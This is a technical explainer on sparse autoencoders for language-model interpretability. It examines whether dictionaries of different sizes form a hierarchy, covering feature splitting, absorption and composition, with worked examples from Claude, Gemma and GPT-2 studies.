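# Feature splitting and nested sparse autoencoders: do dictionary sizes form a hierarchy of scales?

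## What is a sparse dictionary, and when would its features form a hierarchy of scales?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to read the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites a long list of numbers from inside the model as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Many entries have a meaning that a person can put into words, such as mathematics, or text in base64 (a way of writing computer data in letters and digits). Researchers also choose how many entries the dictionary has. A dictionary of 16,000 entries and one of a million, both trained on the same model, describe the same internal states, but the larger one's entries are usually more specific. It is an open question whether dictionaries of different sizes form a hierarchy of scales, like a map of countries and a map of streets. If they do, it is also unclear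 whether the levels come from the model or only from the way people train dictionaries.

### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations together form an activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its text.

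It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. In language models that seems to be rare. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for meaning in directions instead, that is, in patterns across many neurons. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words: start from the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, accordingly write an activation vector as a weighted sum,

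x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each a is the strength with which that feature is present. Most features are absent from most inputs, so most of the a's are zero.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that can tolerate a little overlap can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.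 When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

When features overlap, different combinations of them can land on the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours placed 120 degrees apart in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red made of one third red and nothing else lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so the point alone doesn't tell us which colour it was. If we allow only sparse mixtures, here those with at most two of the three colours, every point corresponds to exactly one colour, though we lose salmon and white.

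These toy cases prove that superposition can happen. In a large trained model, it remains a well-motivated hypothesis because nobody has a list of the features to check against. People built the SAE on the assumption that the hypothesis holds.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

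z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants (biases), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one unit of the dictionary, called a latent. The matching column of D, normally of length 1, is the latent's decoder direction. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width. It is usually many times the dimension of x, because the dictionary is meant to separate more features than x has dimensions.

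The ReLU is important for recovering features that share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A linear readout never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A readout with a ReLU fails only when both features are present at once, which happens on one input in ten thousand if each is present independently on 1% of inputs.

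Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the reconstruction error, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², small on average. That alone would not produce anything readable, because a large dictionary can reconstruct well by using all of its latents a little. Something has to keep most of z at zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two usual ways. The older one adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ:

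loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A larger λ makes the code sparser, but the penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero, which distorts them. TopK instead drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z on each input, setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU, a third common design, gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays at zero.

Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active per input. TopK sets L0 to k, but with an L1 penalty researchers have to tune λ to get the L0 they want.

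In the colour plane, a dictionary could have three latents whose decoder directions are red, green and blue, with the same three vectors as the encoder's rows and all biases set to zero. If the input is pure red, x = (1, 0), the encoder takes the dot product of x with each row and gets 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves z = (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 1 × (1, 0), so one active latent reconstructs the input with zero error.

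Mixing full red with 0.8 of green gives a second input, x = (0.6, 0.69). The three products are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, so z = (0.6, 0.3, 0). The encoder finds the right two colours but gives them values that are too low, because red and green point partly against each other and each lowers the other's product. The decoder returns (0.45, 0.26), with a squared error of 0.21, and an L1 penalty would add 0.9λ to that. TopK with k = 1 would keep only red and return (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.48. L0 over the two inputs is 1.5 without TopK and 1 with it. A sparser description is less accurate, and every SAE has to trade one against the other. In practice the weights are learned from data, and Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors.

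Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor to Gemma Scope in December, and Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists widths of 16k, 64k, 256k and 1m, each with target L0 values from 10–20 up to 60–150. Even the widest of these dictionaries therefore describes a typical token with a few dozen to a hundred or so latents.

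A dictionary can have the lowest possible error and L0 and still contain no structure, so these two measures alone can't identify the best dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could hold a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent.

### Latents are not features

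Early papers used the word "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever the network itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the units latents, and the distinction is important for any discussion of hierarchy. Anyone can inspect a latent directly, but a feature is a property that the network is supposed to represent, and a latent may capture all of it, part of it, or none of it. Shi and colleagues note that the researcher chooses the dictionary size, while the number of features in the network is unknown.

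Researchers have not settled what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it works only if the set of such properties stops changing once networks reach some size. They also considered counting any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", or only properties humans understand, which would exclude anything a network might discover before we do. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the former.

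A plausible label is weak evidence that a latent is a feature. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of a dictionary at their random starting values, or held its directions close to them, and trained only the rest. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on how well a description in words predicts when a latent fires, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Trained directions still have value, since a frozen dictionary did markedly worse than trained ones when Makelov and colleagues (2025) edited latents to control a known circuit in the language model GPT-2.

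### Parents and children

A comma is one kind of punctuation mark. If a network represents both properties, "punctuation mark" is the parent feature and "comma" is a child, which means "comma" is present only when "punctuation mark" is. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses "dog" and "labrador" in the same way. In the weighted sum above, a comma contributes the punctuation direction plus the comma direction, and a semicolon contributes the punctuation direction plus the semicolon direction.

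The natural dictionary for this would have one latent per feature, with two of them active on each comma. Training is not guaranteed to find it, because a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions would reconstruct every comma just as well while matching neither feature. We can directly observe only the latents' directions and firing patterns, so "falls under" has to mean roughly that the specific latent fires only where the general one does, allowing for some noise.

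A handful of such pairs is also not enough to form a hierarchy of scales. On maps, every street lies in some country, and the countries remain in the atlas when someone prints a street plan. For dictionaries to be comparable, these relationships would have to hold for whole levels, as the following four tests specify. The tests were made for this question and are not an agreed standard in the field.

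- Refinement: each specific latent falls under a general one.
- Persistence: the general latents survive in larger dictionaries.
- Robustness: other random seeds, other training data and other training objectives give the same levels.
- Sufficiency: the coarse level by itself predicts or controls what it describes.

These properties can hold or fail in almost any combination. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for punctuation, and a large one has latents for commas, full stops and semicolons but none for punctuation in general. Refinement holds because each new latent falls under the old one, but persistence fails because the general latent is gone. This replacement of a general latent by several specific ones is called feature splitting, and it is common. Now suppose the large dictionary keeps the punctuation latent and adds one that fires on commas and on the word "and". Persistence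 holds, but refinement fails because the new latent doesn't fall under any latent in the small dictionary.

A dictionary could pass both of these tests and still tell us little about the network. Training starts from random numbers, and another seed might group the same material differently. Agreement between seeds helps, but it cannot rule out a bias that every run shares. The clearest case is a nested dictionary, which researchers train so that its first few latents, then a larger initial group, and so on, each reconstruct the input on their own. Shi and colleagues remark that the nesting "supplies a hierarchy in advance", which is different from showing that the model uses one. Dorrell asks more generally whether an SAE's strange behavior reflects the network or a distortion from the tool, and argues that the training objective is enough to produce several well-known oddities. Robustness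 therefore has to cover objectives as well as seeds, and it is the most important test of whether the levels come from the network or the tool. It does not establish refinement, however, because the same latents could appear in every run without forming any hierarchy.

Sufficiency is also a separate property, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, not to preserve what the model does with them. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an ordinary SAE with 593 latents near a single high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output. A variant they trained partly on the model's output had two latents there. The ordinary SAEs in that study were stable across seeds, so a dictionary can reproduce reliably and still use many latents for something that hardly affects the model's behaviour.

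A coarse description can work well without belonging to any hierarchy. A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, may detect punctuation very well with no finer level underneath it. Good detection also doesn't show that the network uses the property, since probes can detect many properties of the input even in networks with random weights. Control is therefore the stronger half of the sufficiency test. Bricken and colleagues proposed similar criteria for any good decomposition: people can interpret when each unit is active, its effects on later layers fit that interpretation, and the units together account for a significant part of what the layer does. For a hierarchy of scales, the coarse level would have to meet these criteria with the fine latents switched off.

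## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

The term "feature splitting" comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same 512 neurons of a small language model and compared the latents. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Later studies confirmed that larger dictionaries have more specific latents. But they also found that some specific latents have no general counterpart and others have more than one, and neither kind fits a tree.

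### The base64 and San Francisco examples

The three base64 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary together fired on about the same text as the single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it most and found that they encoded ordinary text. One clue was its response to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces.

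At least some splits follow distinctions that matter for the model's output, such as the one between letters and digits. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token almost never comes right before another. This is probably why the digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did. Bricken and colleagues found the same kind of difference with the word "the". In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in machine learning text, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup".

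Base64 passes the refinement test, since three specific latents fall under one general one, but it fails the persistence test because the 4,096-latent dictionary had no latent for base64 as a whole. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary could summarize a large one, covering the same content less precisely. If so, it would not matter much which size a researcher picked.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained much larger dictionaries on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial Anthropic model. The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. One latent in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it. Its neighbours, the latents with the most similar directions, include latents for particular places in San Francisco.

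The smallest dictionary has broader, related latents. One fires on popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Another fires on transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. Based on meaning alone, either could be the parent of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, but in a tree each latent can have only one parent.

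The number of working latents grew more slowly than the dictionaries did. About 2% of latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents, so a 32-fold increase in dictionary size produced only an 11-fold increase in working latents. Some of the "dead" latents may represent very rare concepts, which would fit Templeton and colleagues' finding that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary must be to have a latent for it.

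These examples show that splitting happens, but not how common it is. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge, tourism and transport latents because they were easy to interpret, and warn that they are not representative. Researchers have also come to view splitting less favourably. Shi and colleagues list it as a documented failure of SAEs, because a dictionary can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features across several latents.

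### Matching latents across sizes

To count splits, we need a rule for matching latents in a large dictionary to those in a small one. Researchers usually compare either the latents' decoder directions or their activations on the same text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared the two methods on dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. The methods agreed well above a decoder cosine similarity of 0.5, with one accounting for 87% of the variance in the other.

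They can disagree badly about parents and children, though. Suppose the directions for "punctuation mark" and "comma" are perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and the small dictionary has a punctuation latent along p. If the large dictionary has a comma latent along p + c, its cosine with the punctuation latent is 1/√2, or about 0.71. But if the large dictionary has separated the two properties, as we would hope, its comma latent points along c alone and the cosine is 0. Matching by direction would then find no parent for the comma latent, even though it fires only on punctuation.

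Comparing activations avoids this problem but creates another. If every activation is either 0 or 1 and commas make up a tenth of all punctuation, the cosine between the two latents' activations is √0.1, or about 0.32. That looks like a weak match, although the comma latent is a perfect child. Bricken and colleagues therefore computed the cosine only over tokens where one latent fires, then only over tokens where the other fires, and kept the larger value. In this example, the cosine over comma tokens is 1.

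They then linked two latents if the value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold partly to keep the graph small enough to display, but it is lenient. For on-off activations, the cosine over the specific latent's tokens is the square root of its activation coverage, the share of its firings on which its supposed parent also fires. A cosine of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a coverage of only 16%, whereas a true child should have a coverage close to 100%. A stricter threshold would remove links, which would eliminate some apparent splits and some cases in which a specific latent seemed to have two parents.

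An automatic rule can miss splits too. The smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had some odd latents that each seemed to fire on every instance of a single token, such as a word-initial "P". Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P", each firing in a different context. Bricken and colleagues found these by reading examples, not by cosine similarity. So any count of splits depends on the measure and threshold as well as the dictionaries.

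### Latents with no plausible ancestor

Some methods assign every latent an ancestor, even if it doesn't have one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller dictionary with the most similar decoder direction. The dictionaries were trained on text embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine learning papers, with one vector summarising each abstract. The paper mostly compared three TopK dictionaries, which had 3,072 latents (k = 16), 6,144 latents (k = 32) and 9,216 latents (k = 64).

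Some latents barely changed as the dictionary grew. All three astronomy dictionaries had exactly one latent for O-type stars (very hot, massive stars), with cosine similarities above 0.98. When O'Neill and colleagues held k at 16 and varied only the dictionary size, over 1,100 latents in the smallest dictionary had near-identical counterparts in both larger ones, with cosine similarities above 0.95. That number fell sharply at higher k. So a good part of a small dictionary can carry over to larger ones without splitting, at least when the code is very sparse.

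All three dictionaries had a general latent for periodicity, and the largest also had one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (galaxies whose bright jets point at us). Unlike in the base64 case, the general latent remained alongside the specific one.

The most useful example is a false split produced by nearest-neighbour matching. All three dictionaries had a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of unstable star. The largest had two more latents whose nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionaries was that star latent. One was for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe a universe that is not uniform, and the other was for Lyman-break galaxies, which are very distant. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the match came from the abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a match, so it treated both latents as splits of the star latent even though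 neither resembled any latent in the smaller dictionaries.

Two features with a high cosine similarity may not share a meaning either. When O'Neill and colleagues compared an astronomy dictionary with a machine learning one, they found pairs of features with cosines above 0.95 that had little in common beyond wording. One pair matched "substructure in dark matter and galaxies" with "subgraphs and their representations".

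This study examines embeddings of whole abstracts, not the internal activations of a language model, which limits how far it applies to our question. In the traced examples, k also rises with dictionary size, so we can't attribute every difference to size. However, O'Neill and colleagues varied the two separately when they compared overall similarity, and raising either one made the nearest matches less alike.

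### Adding and swapping latents

Leask and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which they named SAE stitching, of whether a latent in a large dictionary carries anything new. They add the latent to the small dictionary and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the small dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small dictionary already covered that information and the combined dictionary counts it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

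They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304. Testing every combination of latents would have taken far too much computation, so they divided the latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with the small dictionary, using a threshold of 0.7. They chose 0.7 because, when they added latents one at a time, those below it tended to reduce the error and those above it tended to increase it.

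In the comparison between dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one (43%) fell below the similarity threshold and counted as novel. The remaining 879 are only 111 more than the small dictionary contains, so if most of the small dictionary's latents have a counterpart in the larger one, splitting explains little of the growth at this step. Differences between training runs don't explain the novel latents either, because 94% of latents had a close match when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. Adding all the novel latents to the small dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, closing about half the gap between the two dictionaries.

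One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary have cosine similarities of about 0.3. The small dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text where this latent fires. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents. This is strong evidence that a small dictionary does not summarise everything in a large one.

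Stitching establishes that the small dictionary is missing information, whether whole topics or only details within topics it already covers. It is weaker evidence that the latents it labels novel have no parents. In the punctuation example, a comma latent along c alone would have a cosine of 0 with the punctuation latent, and adding it would reduce the error because the small dictionary cannot represent what is specific to commas. Stitching would label it novel even though it is a perfect child of the punctuation latent. The 43% therefore probably overstates the share of latents that lack a general counterpart.

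The proportion also depends on the cosine similarity threshold that separates novel latents from reconstruction latents. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, adding a latent stopped helping when its best match was above about 0.4. A latent whose best match is 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so we can't compare the percentages directly.

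Leask and colleagues also connected every pair of latents above the threshold. They added the novel latents first, then swapped each connected group in the small dictionary for its counterpart in the large one, moving step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Additions raised L0, and swaps almost always lowered it. Leask and colleagues report that both steps reduced the error on average, but in their breakdown of individual swaps the error usually rose, so the reliable benefit of swapping is a sparser code.

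Across the full set of dictionaries, too, the error fell from 1.89 to 1.14 as the number of latents grew from 3,072 to 98,304, while L0 stayed between 42 and 44. If the larger dictionaries had kept all their general latents firing and added specific ones, we would expect L0 to rise. The flat L0 fits better with specific latents replacing general ones, although L0 alone doesn't show which latents were replaced.

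### Feature composition

In some of the swapped groups, a latent in the larger dictionary closely matched two or more latents in the smaller one, as if it had merged them. Ordinary splitting does not predict this. Leask and colleagues explain it as feature composition, in which independent features end up in a single latent.

Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A large dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one. The large dictionary adds no information, but its code is sparser.

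Training rewards composition, where one latent represents a combination of features, even without a strict limit on the number of active latents. Let "blue" and "square" be directions of length 1 at right angles, both present with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the sum perfectly, with L0 = 2 and a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing midway between them gives the same perfect reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers both L0 and the L1 penalty. But covering every combination of twenty colours and twenty shapes would take 400 combined latents, instead of 40 separate ones. A small dictionary doesn't have room for that many, so composition should become more common as dictionaries grow.

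Bricken and colleagues had already seen something like this in text. Their small dictionaries often had a single latent for a context, such as base64, or for a token, such as a word-initial "P". In larger dictionaries, these latents tended to split into latents for a token in a particular context, and one dictionary had over a hundred latents for "the" alone. Unlike the blue square, these may be more than combinations, because different words are likely to follow "the" in an algebra text than in a text on machine learning. However, both kinds look alike if we only check when they fire. A latent for blue squares fires only on blue things and only on squares, so its activation coverage is 100% under either parent.

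A threshold of 0.7 on the decoder cosine will miss most compositions. A direction exactly midway between two others at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and if it leans even slightly toward one, its cosine with the other drops below the threshold. With three equal parts at right angles, every cosine is 0.58. To find compositions, Leask and colleagues instead trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It breaks down a latent's direction into a few meta-latents, just as an ordinary SAE breaks down an activation vector into latents.

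Leask and colleagues applied a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to the 49,152-latent dictionary of GPT-2. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into sports, sports leagues, activities, references to Ireland and words beginning with R. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary size of 3,072. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the general directions of a small dictionary are still present in a large one, mixed into its specific latents.

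To test whether the breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, though, because the four wrong options were random, and the description "scientists" alone would often be enough to identify the Einstein latent.

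I would not conclude from this that large-dictionary latents are only compositions. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein or rugby, along with the meta-SAE's own errors. We also can't infer how many parents a latent has from its number of parts, because the average of four meta-latents per latent comes from the sparsity level that the researchers chose for training. Ordinary splitting would also leave traces in a meta-SAE, because if every comma, semicolon and full stop latent contains the punctuation direction, the meta-SAE should find it.

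Some of a latent's parts are not broader categories that it belongs to. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Android is an operating system but has only an association with Californian cities, so a shared direction can reflect an association in the text as easily as a general category.

### How far the dictionaries resemble a tree

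In a tree, every specific latent has exactly one parent, and ancestry is consistent across levels, so a latent's grandparent is its parent's parent. O'Neill and colleagues tested the second condition. For each latent in their smallest dictionary, they found its descendants in the largest dictionary twice, first by matching the two dictionaries directly and then by going through the middle one. In a tree, the two sets of descendants would be identical. Some sets were identical, but nearly all of those contained three latents or fewer. Apart from the latents that recurred at all three sizes, the overlap generally ranged from 0 to 0.6.

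The test is hard to pass because a nearest-neighbour search matches every latent, even one like the latent for Lyman-break galaxies, and because k doubled at each step. But the first condition fails too. Bricken and colleagues had already described the structure of their mathematics and physics latents as more complex than a tree, because latents both split and merged from one size to the next. Their lenient threshold may have created some of those merges, but it can't have created them all, since Leask and colleagues found merges in GPT-2 with a much stricter threshold.

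A tree fits somewhat better within a single dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues grouped latents that fire on the same abstracts into "feature families", each with a frequent parent and several rarer children. In the astronomy dictionaries, children typically fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, roughly as expected of separate branches. In machine learning the figure was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method also builds in much of the structure it finds, because it keeps only the strongest connections that form a tree and accepts a connection when two latents fire together on as little as 10% of one latent's firings. Even so, only 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that passed checks on how well a description predicts the family's firing, although poor descriptions could account for some of the rest.

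The latents in dictionaries of different sizes are therefore better described as a network that is tree-like in places. The base64 latents are one such place, and the periodic signals in astronomy are probably another. Elsewhere, a specific latent in a large dictionary may have two or three more general counterparts in a smaller one, as the Einstein latent does, or none that anyone has found. Latents still tend to become narrower as the dictionary grows.

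## Why does an ordinary sparse dictionary lose its general features?

The base64 latent was replaced by three narrower ones when the dictionary grew, even though the language model stayed the same. The most likely cause is the sparsity requirement. If a specific feature appears only when a general one does, an SAE can lower its loss by adding the general feature's direction to the specific latent and leaving the general latent inactive whenever the specific one is active. We can calculate this reduction in loss by hand.

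### What a parent latent costs

Suppose the punctuation and comma features from before have perpendicular unit vectors a and b as their directions, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Punctuation marks make up 10% of tokens and commas 2%. If we ignore all other features, the activation vector is a + b on the 2% of tokens that are commas, a on the 8% that are other punctuation, and zero on the remaining 90%.

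The faithful dictionary has one latent along a and one along b, and both fire on a comma. Its average L0 is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. Each latent has an activation of 1 when it fires, so the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is also 0.12.

If the punctuation latent still points along a but the comma latent points along a + b, the comma latent can reconstruct commas by itself with an activation of √2, as the "blue square" latent does with its inputs. The punctuation latent then only needs to fire on other punctuation, which makes up 8% of inputs. L0 falls to 0.10, and the average L1 penalty falls to 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.41, or about 0.108. Reconstruction is still perfect, so this dictionary has a lower loss than the faithful one.

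An ordinary encoder can compute this code without any biases. If the punctuation latent's encoder row is a − b, its dot product is 1 with a and 0 with a + b. A person reading the latent's examples would take it for a punctuation detector with an unexplained gap at commas.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption and showed that training can reach it in small steps. Suppose a fraction δ of the punctuation direction moves into the comma latent, so that its direction becomes b + δa, and the punctuation latent's activation on commas falls to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, and the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises. The paper's proof ends at a penalty of 0.10 in our example, not 0.108, because it lets the comma latent's direction grow longer than 1. If we hold the length at 1, the two activations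 on a comma add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. A dictionary that started out faithful would therefore drift away from that solution, because every small step lowers the loss.

Full splitting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose five punctuation marks each make up 2% of tokens and each have their own latent. The faithful code activates two latents on every mark, so L0 is 0.20. If all five specific latents absorb the punctuation direction, L0 is 0.10 and the L1 penalty is 0.14. The general punctuation latent then never fires, and the dictionary can use it for something else. A small dictionary has no room for the five specific latents, which would explain why the general latent disappears only as the dictionary grows.

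Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features appeared only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

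Absorption was only partial when the parent feature's strength varied. One latent with a fixed direction cannot reproduce two strengths that vary separately, so the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at only 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. Absorption was also partial in another run, where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. In that run, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

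Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents does not remove the pressure toward absorption. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption with batch TopK, a variant of TopK that keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch. However, they set k to 2, and their inputs contained an average of 2.14 features. The faithful code therefore needed slightly more latents than this limit allows, while an absorbed code needs only 1.9 on average. We can't tell from this test whether absorption would persist with a larger k.

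### Missing first letters in Gemma

To find absorption in a language model, we need a general property whose right answers we know. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters and looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

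None of these SAEs had letter latents that classified words as well as the probes did. At low L0, letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many of the words they should have fired on. At high L0, they fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

One of the narrower SAEs, with an L0 of 59, has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore contributes about as much of the S direction as the main latent would have.

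To check whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not change the model's output. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the gap by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

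This is good evidence that the gap is in the dictionary, not the model. Gemma represented the fact that "short" starts with S and used it to answer, but someone relying on the S latent would have concluded otherwise.

The example also shows how absorption can cause the usual matching rules to miss a parent. The main S latent doesn't fire on the word "short", so activation coverage within this dictionary would count against the relationship. Matching by direction doesn't help much, because the "short" latent encodes much besides the first letter. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, far below the thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 that researchers have used to link latents across dictionaries.

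They measured how often this happens in four steps, which they repeated for each letter.

1. Find the main latents. If adding one more latent to a small probe improves its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, treat the latents together as an ordinary split. In one SAE, for example, the letter L had one latent for the capital and another for the lowercase letter.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
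3. Estimate the effect of zeroing each active latent on the model's answer for those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the letter's direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the word has little effect.

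The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and it varied widely from letter to letter. Both trends fit the punctuation arithmetic. A specific latent has to exist before it can absorb anything, and larger dictionaries have more specific latents. At a lower L0, using one fewer active latent benefits the SAE more. In a dictionary too small to give the child its own latent, part of the child's direction can leak into the parent latent, which is a different error called feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and adjusting dictionary size or sparsity was not enough to remove it.

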